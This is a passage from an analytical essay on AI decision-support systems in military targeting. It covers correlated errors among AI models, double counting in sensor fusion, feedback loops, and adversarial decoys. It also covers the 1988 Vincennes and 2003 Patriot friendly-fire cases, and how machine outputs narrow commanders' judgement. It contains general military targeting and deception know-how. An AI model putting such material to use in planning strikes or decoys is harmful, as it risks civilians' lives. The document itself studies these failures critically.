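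False corroboration is agreement between systems that looks independent but comes from a shared source or flaw. Two systems may read the same blurred image, rely on the same outdated map, or have been trained on the same pictures. Stewart and Hinds advise users to check the output of an AI decision-support system against several sources, but the number of sources is a poor guide to the value of such a check because the sources may not be independent.

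### How often AI models share errors

There is a formula for how often two checkers will accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

rate of shared false acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is zero, only the first term remains. In the invented example both rates are 5 percent, so independent systems share a false flag on 0.25 percent of harmless objects. In the shared-data case the figure is 3 percent, twelve times as high, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58.

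Gorbett and colleagues then measured ρ by giving 15 openly available language models true and false claims from five datasets and comparing the models in pairs. The correlation between the errors in their text answers averaged about 0.25, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. As many as 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. With a correlation of 0.25, about 142 false flags would remain in the invented example, and 36 percent of all flags would be right. That is better than one system alone, but far below the 77 percent expected if the systems' errors were independent.

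Buying from different suppliers helped only slightly. In tests that read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. A second method of reading the models showed no improvement. Each model's own error rate mattered about as much as how similar the two models were.

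Models also tend to make the same mistake when several answers are possible. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions given to 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Two highly accurate models may still share fewer mistakes in total, because each makes fewer, but their agreement on a hard case is weaker evidence than it appears.

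Adding more models soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine leading models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items where the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. Because the models' errors were correlated, the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. The task was harder than many practical ones because the sample deliberately included items on which people disagree. The human annotators' errors were also correlated, but less so, and by the same measure the annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

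The effect is even stronger in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people in a crowd. A headquarters that asks three models to predict what an enemy will do may therefore learn little more than it would from one.

None of these studies tested target recognition, so their numbers do not apply to it directly. Language models learn from much the same public text, so they may repeat the same misconceptions. Military detection models learn from images, often from a much smaller supply. If two such models analyze the same photograph, their errors could easily be more correlated than those of the language models, while errors from a camera and a radio receiver could be much less correlated.

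Models that find a named object in a picture and draw a box around it offer a closer comparison. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) examined cases where models boxed the wrong object. For two of the models, 86 and 78 percent of these errors were on items that at least one other model also got wrong. Depending on the model, 21 to 44 percent of the errors stayed the same across seven views of the item. The samples were small (52 to 76 errors each), and two models can fail on the same picture without choosing the same wrong object. Even so, checking again with similar software evidently leaves many mistakes in place.

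### What an independent source adds

Consulting a different source can catch more errors than repeating a check. In Shi and colleagues' tests on visual tasks, a second run of GPT-6.1 caught 17 percent of the objects or targets the first run had missed, while a different, cheaper model caught 61 percent. The different model also flagged more items, which meant more checking. In some tasks, looking at an enlarged part of the original image also helped, because it gave the model detail that the first pass had lacked.

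The same reasoning is the best argument for data fusion. A camera system may mislabel a harvester as a howitzer because of its shape, but shape doesn't affect what a radio receiver picks up. If the receiver detected no transmissions, that would be evidence against the label, though weak, because artillery crews can turn off their radios. In principle, a linked system can therefore find errors that an analyst with one image would miss.

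Waiting for corroboration delays decisions. *Decision Age* (2026) models a surveillance network that accepts a detection only when enough sensors support it, to limit false alarms. In the baseline case, information was 4.2 seconds old when the system reached a decision, and the corroboration rule accounted for 42 percent of that age. A more relaxed rule cut the total to 1.6 seconds. A few seconds can matter a great deal when a missile is approaching, though they hardly matter for a strike that staff have planned for three days.

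### Counting the same evidence twice

Networks can also produce false corroboration without any error in the original data. *State Estimation* (2026), a text on how machines infer positions from measurements, describes two connected robots that repeatedly exchange estimates. Each robot treats the incoming message as new evidence, although the message already contains information that robot sent earlier. The text calls this circular reasoning, and engineers also call it double counting.

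Suppose two drones each locate a howitzer with a typical error of 10 metres, and their errors are independent. Combining the two measurements properly reduces the typical error to about 7 metres. But suppose the drones send their estimates back and forth, and each drone's software treats every incoming estimate as new data. After the first message, one drone counts two measurements. After the second, the other counts three, and the next two messages raise the count to five and then eight. The software now reports a typical error of 3.5 metres, although there are still only two measurements. The estimated position may be no worse than before, but the reported error is half what it should be, and a planner might rely on it when choosing a weapon or calculating the danger to a nearby house.

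Engineers have worked on this for decades. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) cites a 1996 paper by J. K. Uhlmann on combining estimates whose correlations are unknown. The best-known method is covariance intersection. For two estimates of one quantity with variances P_A and P_B (the variance is the square of the typical error), the combined variance P follows from

1/P = ω/P_A + (1−ω)/P_B

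where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The combined position uses the same weights. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates would add 1/P_A and 1/P_B in full. Covariance intersection makes the weights add up to one, so two reports of the same measurement cannot count as two measurements.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example in which two estimates each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion would give a combined variance of 0.5. Covariance intersection gives 1, so there is no gain in stated precision when the relationship between the estimates is unknown. For the two drones, it would keep the stated error at 10 metres however many messages they exchanged.

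If the two drones really are independent, this cautious method loses the improvement from 10 to 7 metres. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) shows that the resulting limit on the error can be very conservative. Engineers can do better when they know part of the correlation. For example, *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) uses components that the errors are known to share.

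The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that, where possible, systems share the new information in each measurement instead of their full estimates. It also advises engineers to keep checking whether actual errors match the stated ones, since a persistent mismatch suggests they have overlooked a correlation. To do this, engineers need some way to establish the truth afterwards. It is unclear whether Maven uses any of these methods.

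Covariance intersection works on quantities such as position and speed, and it needs a reliable uncertainty estimate for each input. It does not help when two systems both mistake a harvester for a howitzer. For yes-or-no alerts, a simpler approach is to give less weight to common signals. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on computer-security alerts. A method that treated every signal as separate evidence raised 290 false alarms a day. Discounting common signals reduced that to 30 while detecting the same share of attacks.

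In that study, false alarms also rose by 64 percent when the fusion software had no inventory linking devices to their owners. It treated a person's computer and account as two separate entities, each with half the evidence. The reverse mistake may be worse in targeting. If several relatives share a phone, software that treats them as one person combines all their movements and contacts.

Language-model agents can double count evidence when they exchange ordinary prose. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed single false statements through six common frameworks in which such agents work together. The agents reused and restated one another's messages until a small error became a shared conclusion. In their model, a falsehood spreads if agents adopt it from their neighbours faster than they drop it, and denser connections make this more likely. In one set of tests,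 every agent in a network with a central agent ended up repeating the false statement. Restatement also hides the error's origin, because a later version may share few words with the first.

Xie and colleagues limited the spread of a false statement by recording which message each claim came from. This stopped the statement from taking over in at least 89 percent of runs. Targeting records would need similar source information for a user to discover that three reports of a howitzer all come from one photograph.

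### Outputs that return as data

Feedback occurs when a system's output later becomes part of its own input. For example, analysts' verdicts on Maven's detections go back to the developers. These verdicts can correct a model's errors, but they can also train it to repeat them.

The shared-data case produced 81 true and 297 false flags. If reviewers accept every true flag and reject nine out of ten false ones, which may be optimistic, about 30 false flags enter the training data as confirmed targets and make up 27 percent of the confirmed examples. A model trained on them will learn to classify some harvesters as howitzers. If developers later test the new model against the same reviewers' verdicts, the test will count those mistakes as correct.

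Nobody reviewed the ten valid targets that A missed, so the record has no verdict on them, and developers cannot learn from it that A missed them. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes this gap in automated decisions about transactions. Flagged cases produce files and reviews, but a case the system wrongly passes looks the same as a harmless one. As missed cases build up, the usual statistics, including how often people overrule the system, may stay steady.

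Feedback can also occur without retraining, when A's flags influence where commanders collect intelligence. Suppose that commanders move a drone to a valley because A has flagged several objects there. A will falsely flag another 50 of every 1,000 harmless objects the drone observes, and these flags may appear to confirm that the valley was worth watching. Commanders could detect the problem from the number of flags per hour of observation, but not from a map that shows only the flags.

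Records about people carry a similar risk. Holland Michel points out that software can count the calls between two phones exactly, but that treating them as a sign of an organisational tie is an assumption. If a system wrongly labels someone as a courier, the people who phone that person may then appear to have a suspicious contact. Once some of them are labelled as suspicious too, the first person also appears to have suspicious contacts. Each new score looks like fresh evidence, although they all depend on the original mistake.

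How quickly this happens depends partly on how often the systems change. Holland Michel reports that some armed forces envisage users training systems in real time in response to failures. Faster updates could remove a known fault within hours, but they would also leave less time to notice that a batch of verdicts was wrong. There is less evidence on feedback in targeting than on the other processes, and it comes mostly from reasoning about how such systems store and reuse results. It seems clear that feedback corrects a system only if some of the returning information, such as an inspection on the ground, does not depend on the system's earlier output.

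### Deliberate deception upstream

The errors described so far are accidental, but in war an opponent will also try to cause them. Holland Michel mentions fake radio signals and fake online media as ways to corrupt the data that a decision-support system receives. Opponents may also alter an input so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, often in a way the model's operators cannot detect. Stewart and Hinds give the example of an attack that makes a targeting system identify school buses as enemy vehicles.

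Deception can enter at several points. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) distinguishes attacks on what the sensors observe, on the sensors themselves, on the reports they send, and on the process by which a network reaches agreement. A decoy changes what the sensors observe and requires no computer access. An attack on the reports does require access, but inspecting the sensor will not reveal it because the sensor still works correctly.

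Bayes' rule also shows why tests without decoys are a poor guide to performance against an enemy who uses them. A flag from system A had a likelihood ratio of 18 because A flagged 90 percent of valid targets and only 5 percent of other objects. If an enemy builds decoys that A also flags 90 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio between valid targets and decoys is 1, so a flag does not help distinguish them.

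Linking affects how far a deception spreads. If three systems rely on one camera, an opponent who fools the camera gets three agreeing outputs. Work by Xie and colleagues suggests that false information does most damage when it enters at a point with many connections, and a shared platform has such points by design. If the systems use separate sensors, the opponent has to build a decoy that also gives off the right heat and radio signals. If the decoy fails on any of these, the systems' outputs disagree, and the network can show that disagreement to its users.

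## Two failures in linked air-defence systems, 1988 and 2003

Investigators have documented some older air-defence accidents in more detail than any recent strike involving AI. In 1988 a US Navy cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Both weapon systems followed rules that programmers had written and used no machine learning, but the people who fired relied on information that had passed through several machines and other people.

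### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus A300 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. The plane was Iran Air's scheduled flight to Dubai, leaving 27 minutes late. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing about 290 people.

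The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and combined the results with other data. Four large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, crew members had to select it and read the figures on a small display at their own console.

Aegis also recorded its data on tape. For the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the tapes with the crew's testimony and found that the two often disagreed.

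| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, 6,160 feet | Reported a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles away, 7,000 feet | Told the task force commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:53 | 16 miles away, 11,230 feet | Soon began reporting that it was descending |
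| 06:54 | 10 miles away, 12,950 feet | Fired |

The F-14 report came from the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio challenge that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The airliner's transponder replied correctly throughout, using a type of code common to civilian and military aircraft. But the ship's identification supervisor also saw a military code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his console at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. Operators had to adjust the range for receiving replies by hand, so it stayed set to the area near the airport as the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that the military code could have come from an aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

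Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner, but the supervisor announced the code over an internal voice circuit, and another crew member tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on the large screen. Everyone in the room could see the label, but they could not see that it was based on a momentary signal.

The task force commander, aboard a ship in Bahrain, agreed to the plan to fire but told the Vincennes to warn the aircraft first. The identification was one of his reasons for agreeing, but he could not check it because he had no usable real-time data link. His approval was a review point, but he had little to review except the Vincennes's own conclusion.

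In the last minute or so, the crew member who coordinated tactical information repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending. Fogarty suggested that he might have mistaken the falling range for altitude, or that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. Three others supported the crew member's reports, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that view independently. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him, and testified that he "had no reason to doubt them."

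Senior officers disagreed about whether these errors changed the outcome. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, and argued that even without the F-14 label the crew would have treated the aircraft as "assumed hostile", because it was approaching from a partly military airfield during a battle and did not answer warnings.

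### What the USS Sides concluded, and the change of track number

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its operators saw the aircraft climbing and read IFF codes close to the correct one, and two of them judged it to be a civilian flight. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's tactical response, who did not remember being told. The captain separately decided that the aircraft was no threat, based on its path relative to his ship, the F-14's ability to attack ships, the absence of military radar signals and past experience. He then turned his attention to another aircraft.

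The published timeline does not show anyone passing this judgement to the Vincennes. Sides did radio its own warning to the aircraft, apparently quoting the correct IFF code, and a radio operator on the Vincennes heard another ship's warning at about that time. However, the Vincennes crew faced a different situation from the Sides crew, because the airliner was flying towards the Vincennes and the ship was also in a gun battle.

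The track number the ships used to identify the airliner also changed during the flight. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474 over Link 11, a radio link for sharing radar data. The number later became 4131, probably because the Sides had also assigned one and the linked systems kept only one of the two. By 06:52 the number 4474 belonged to another aircraft 110 nautical miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes called up that aircraft's data for five seconds. The other aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and the airliner at about 360.

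Anyone who still used the old number would therefore have seen the wrong aircraft's speed and altitude. Two crew members later remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, but neither was at the console where the operator had looked up 4474. Memories were also unreliable. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty traced to a reading taken as the airliner fell after the missile hit.

Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on Link 11 because no two aircraft shared the number 4131. Someone could still have asked about 4474, and investigators could not recover what the captain and two of his senior officers did at their consoles. The number change may have caused confusion, but the investigation did not establish it as a cause.

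### How investigators divided the causes

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He attributed the crew's errors mainly to stress, lack of time and a captain occupied with the gunboats. The captain had less than four minutes from learning of the possible threat to deciding to fire. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

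The equipment worked, but its design made some of the crew's mistakes easier to make. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and look for a way to make the IFF listening range follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also asked for a review of IFF training, better methods for distinguishing airliners from threats, and research on stress. Crowe wanted displays that separated crucial information from the rest. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist nevertheless censured the officer who had advised the captain on air threats, but the Secretary of Defense ordered the censure withdrawn.

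### The British Tornado

The Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 were there mainly to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called this part of their work a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage.

Even a very low error rate was dangerous because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

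On 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, flying directly at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They received no identification friend or foe (IFF) reply from the aircraft and fired, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry, which found that the classification rules were too broad. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, when they should have concentrated on the known threat from Iraq. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

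The board also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew could have followed procedures for returning without IFF, but only if they knew it had failed. The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded the codes for it, which the board thought made the accident more likely. If a power failure disabled the whole transponder, though, this second check would have failed too.

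Poor communications also contributed to the accident. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly even without an IFF reply. The poor connection may also explain why the battery lacked the simpler codes.

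US Central Command put more weight on the transponder failure. It found no negligence and said the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). McCarthy's thesis on the case, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), argues that accidents can result from unsafe interactions even when no single part fails. The British findings fit this approach better than the American ones do. The transponder did fail, but that put the aircraft in danger only because of the broad rules, the training and the missing information.

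### The US Navy F/A-18

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for decades, reports that commanders then had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. The batteries could remain in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch.

On 2 April 2003 a battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake. The operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to a Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The centre ordered two missiles to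 be launched, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In this case the links worked and spread the mistake. The operators treated the reports as separate confirmations, although the two batteries used the same type of equipment and could have shared a flaw. This looks like false corroboration, but the summary did not explain why either battery had misidentified the jet, so a shared cause remains an inference.

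Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference caused the system to display a missile track where there was no missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor then searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

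The two accounts disagree about the track and the order. Central Command's account is the official finding, while Hawley later led research for the Army on why the shootdowns happened. If he is right about the order, the standby rule failed because the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

There is other evidence of false tracks. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) recounts that Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, saw operators deal with missile targets that did not exist and others that were really US aircraft. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the physicist Theodore Postol hypothesized that two similar radars tracking one aircraft could create a "ghost" missile. Neither Central Command's summary nor Hawley's account adopts this hypothesis.

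### What the Patriot reviews recommended

The Defense Science Board recommended better links and more human control. It found that Patriot, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft lacked the data links and track-matching methods they needed for a shared picture. It wanted more operator oversight of major system actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and for safe return corridors for aircraft. The board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the failures.

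The British inquiry recommended closer coordination between those who planned the use of airspace and those who ran operations. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry also recommended an IFF check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. (Another US cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024,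 as described in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.)

### What carries over to AI decision support

The two cases suggest that links between air-defence systems can reduce errors or reinforce them, depending on whether they add independent information. A better connection to headquarters might have saved the Tornado's crew, because headquarters might have known that a British jet was due back, which the battery's radar could not show. The connections between the Patriot sites made operators more confident in their mistake about the F/A-18, although the second battery mostly supplied another reading from the same kind of radar. The same distinction between independent and repeated evidence applies to AI-DSS.

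The "F-14" tag appeared on the large screen without the evidence behind it, much as an AI-DSS target label can reach a commander without its confidence score or provenance. The task force commander's approval shows why a reviewer needs access to that evidence, and the launcher order shows why people need to know what the connected machines will do next.

The Vincennes crew believed one another over correct data from Aegis, whereas the Patriot crews relied too much on their system's classifications, which is consistent with automation bias. Advice to trust machines less would therefore not have prevented both failures.

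The comparison with AI-DSS is weaker in other respects. These crews believed they were under attack and had at most a few minutes to decide, whereas staff planning a strike days ahead can usually wait for more information. Time-sensitive strikes are a closer match. The British board could also identify the rule that had misclassified the Tornado and say how to narrow it, but investigators may not be able to do this with a machine-learning model.

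Accident reports also cannot show how often linked systems fail, because nobody wrote a comparable report each time a data link prevented a mistaken shot.

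## How machine outputs narrow the choices people are given

People who use linked AI-DSS can be free to refuse a proposed action but have little information with which to judge it, like the commander who approved the USS Vincennes's plan to fire in 1988. This can happen even when they have hours to decide, because each person starts from what earlier systems have selected, labelled and ranked.

Suppose the howitzer beside the farm in the earlier example is really a harvester, and a family has taken shelter in the farmhouse. Two pieces of information would justify calling off a strike. The detection model scored "farm machinery" almost as high as "artillery", and two days earlier a drone filmed people carrying mattresses into the house. The case is invented, but it uses only functions that armed forces already have or that researchers expect them to adopt.

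### One target and five people

The image analyst sees only part of what the sensors recorded. In his report for the ICRC, Holland Michel expects systems to save time by displaying only vehicles whose behaviour fits a pattern of interest, instead of every vehicle in an area. Somebody has to define that pattern. Ekelhof describes a US project to flag mobile missile launchers when they change from a harmless posture to a threatening one. Developers must first teach the program what "normal" looks like, and if they use images taken in winter, a harvester in a field may look abnormal.

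The analyst's screen shows a box around the object, labelled "artillery", but does not show the second label, which scored almost as high. She can still open the photograph and recognise a harvester, and she has a better chance of doing so than anyone later in the process. But she has hundreds of boxes to check and this one looks like all the others, so she accepts the label.

The target developer has to establish what the object does for the enemy and why it matters. He asks a language model to summarise the reports and video on enemy artillery near the farm. The summary is an accurate answer to his question, but it leaves out the mattresses, which have nothing to do with artillery. To learn about the family, he would have to ask a different question or watch the video himself. Software also ranks the target third out of forty. Holland Michel points out that such a ranking requires someone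 to first put numbers on qualities such as military significance. The developer can dispute the rank only if he knows which numbers produced it.

The weapons planner receives a target that two people have already accepted. Her software offers three ways to strike it, ranked by how soon each could hit. The program only matches weapons to targets, so it doesn't list the option of watching the farm for another day. Holland Michel gives the example of a planning tool that puts speed first when the presence of civilians calls for reducing harm. He also notes that planners may adjust a strike until the collateral damage estimate falls. They may do so in good faith, to protect civilians, but this can replace asking whether they should strike at all.

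The lawyer has to judge whether the object is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. No system has answered either question, but the word "artillery" appears on every page, so the first question hardly seems open. Anna Greipl argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that AI outputs influence how people apply the law even when those outputs do not classify anyone's legal status. Her example is software that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may wrongly flag a civilian with a disability who moves in a way that the training data did not cover, and users who share the assumptions built into the system are unlikely to notice the mistake.

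A label can also change which rules apply. Holland Michel writes that if a system labels a threat "imminent", a commander could claim the right to act under less strict requirements for estimating collateral damage.

Finally, the commander sees one page with a map, a target labelled as a howitzer, a recommended weapon, a low collateral damage estimate and the lawyer's approval. In the NATO process that Ekelhof describes, she can approve the target, disapprove it or suspend it, for example because the intelligence is too weak. She is free to refuse but has no reason to, because the detection model's second label was never passed on, the footage of the mattresses is still in the video archive, and nobody has proposed waiting. If she refuses on instinct and the gun is real, it may fire on her own troops that evening. She could ask for another look, but she has no more reason to ask about this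 target than about the other thirty-nine. Approving the strike is reasonable given the information she has, but it would probably kill the family.

Missing information of this kind played a part in a 2015 US air attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, apparently without any AI involved. Operators had failed to load a no-strike list into the aircraft's guidance system, which according to Holland Michel contributed to the hospital being mistaken for a Taliban compound. When a display shows no protected sites, an operator can't tell from it whether there are none nearby or nobody has loaded the list.

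Psychology may also help explain why people in the commander's position do not look further. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) draw on Daniel Kahneman's observation that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat missing information as if it did not exist. A first suggestion also acts as an anchor, keeping later judgements close to it. Amoroso and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of how reviewers treat machine-made target lists, but experiments would have to show how often reviewers behave this way.

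### From several judgements to one

Five people made separate judgements about the farm. Holland Michel's larger concern is that a single system will take over most of these judgements and leave the user with only one.

He starts from the fact that a measurement means nothing until someone assumes what it indicates. A simple tool may show only that a car is travelling faster than those around it, leaving the user to decide whether that makes it a threat. A more complex tool may mark a car as hostile because it is moving unusually, has come from a certain area and appeared soon after an enemy attack. The complex tool contains assumptions that the user would otherwise have made or rejected.

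One system might detect a target, estimate its role, simulate several attacks and select the best plan. The user receives a single recommendation, cannot easily assess its parts, and can only decide whether to trust the system. That decision becomes harder as the system takes on more tasks. Holland Michel concludes that such systems are likely to "shrink the space for human intervention".

He makes a similar argument about a chain of separate systems, where one identifies a threat, another plans a response and a third picks the weapon. Fewer people are involved between one system's output and the next, and those who remain probably cannot evaluate every output.

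This is largely a forecast. Holland Michel says that the most advanced combinations would "theoretically" automate the whole chain. Maria Riveiro, an expert he interviewed, pointed out that many military personnel still have specific jobs that involve only one kind of decision support. In 2023, the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in a way that was closer to her description, with staff vetting detections before they became targets.

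### Which judgements disappear, move or survive

The farm example can be used to test the argument. The table shows what would probably happen to each judgement if one system carried out every step from detection to a finished plan.

| Judgement | If one system does all the steps |
|---|---|
| Is the object a howitzer? | Moves to the people who choose the training images and the detection threshold |
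| Is it more urgent than other targets? | Moves to the people who set the priority values |
| Do the sources disagree? | Disappears, unless the system displays the disagreement |
| Would it be better to wait? | Disappears, unless designers have made waiting an option |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Stays with the commander, who has fewer facts to go on |

The judgements that disappear are often ones that people made without being assigned to. An analyst may remember, for example, that a harvester stood in the same field last year. Some evidence suggests that software can displace this kind of knowledge. O'Hair, Purvis and Brown reported in 1997 on automatic target recognition in three field exercises and in Bosnia. According to Holland Michel's summary, the software tended to increase operators' workload because they lost information they normally relied on, such as past events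 and the surrounding context.

A judgement becomes more general when it moves from an analyst to a designer. The analyst decides about one object and can consider details of its setting, such as the farm and the season, while the engineer who sets a detection threshold decides about every object without seeing any of them. This can be an improvement, since the engineer has test results and more time, and the threshold treats similar cases alike. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* argues, about autonomous weapons, that developers, designers and campaign planners also exercise control, and that focusing on the operator overlooks chances to build control in earlier.

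A small change to a threshold can affect many people. Holland Michel cites anonymous Israeli intelligence officials who described such a change in the first weeks of the war in Gaza in 2023, which lowered the threshold for a system to identify someone as a member of an armed group.

Sometimes users control the filter. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars and other sources. According to the company, it can alert users when the data meet conditions they have set. Staff could change those conditions at harvest time. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and this seems true of Holland Michel's argument, which is strong against a system that delivers only a finished plan but weaker against a platform that puts many functions on one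 screen and still lets users open the photograph, compare the sources and change the ranking.

The commander also still has more to judge than whether to trust the system. She could accept every output and still refuse the strike because peace talks begin the next morning, or because she has few missiles left. Holland Michel's conclusion therefore applies better to questions of fact than to questions about what is worth doing. But people need facts to apply their values, so a commander who would never risk a family to destroy one gun may approve this strike because she does not know the family is there.

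### Distributed agency

Bode prefers to speak of human agency, the capacity to decide and act, rather than "human control", which suggests that the person and the tool are separate. She argues that work with AI produces "distributed agency", meaning that choices arise from people and machines together and cannot be explained by studying either alone.

Several people in the example contributed to the choice to strike the farm within the hour. The designers had the software rank options by speed, the planner took the top one, and the lawyer and the commander assessed that option without comparing it with waiting. Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum, with more room for human agency at one end and more room for machine agency at the other. The farm case would move towards the human end if the planner could have the software compare a strike with another day of surveillance. Even at the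 machine end, people shape the result, because developers build their choices and values into the software.

Questions about human control mainly concern whether a person can understand and stop the strike. Distributed agency also concerns where the options came from, which matters here because the commander could have stopped the strike at any time. It also includes what people gain from AI-DSS. Bode notes that these systems let people search more data than they could otherwise handle, although the outputs lack much of the context needed to understand human behaviour.

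She is sceptical of the common military plan to give people and machines the tasks each does best. She argues that handing a task to a machine also creates new weaknesses, such as people's well-known difficulty staying vigilant. In the example, the analyst no longer has to search the images but must stay alert through hundreds of boxes, most of them correct.

The concept is less useful for setting rules. Bode's spectrum has no unit of measurement, so two observers could disagree about where the farm strike belongs on it, and it does not show how much machine agency is too much. It also does not settle who is to blame, which is a legal question. A rule requiring that a particular officer be able to understand and stop an attack is easier to write and to check.

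### The reply that targeting was always divided

People with experience of targeting might answer that commanders have always chosen from options that others prepared. Ekelhof makes the fullest case for this view of control. In the NATO process, groups of staff and advisers examine each target before the commander decides. The commander relies on their summaries, and they have long used software to estimate weapon effects and collateral damage.

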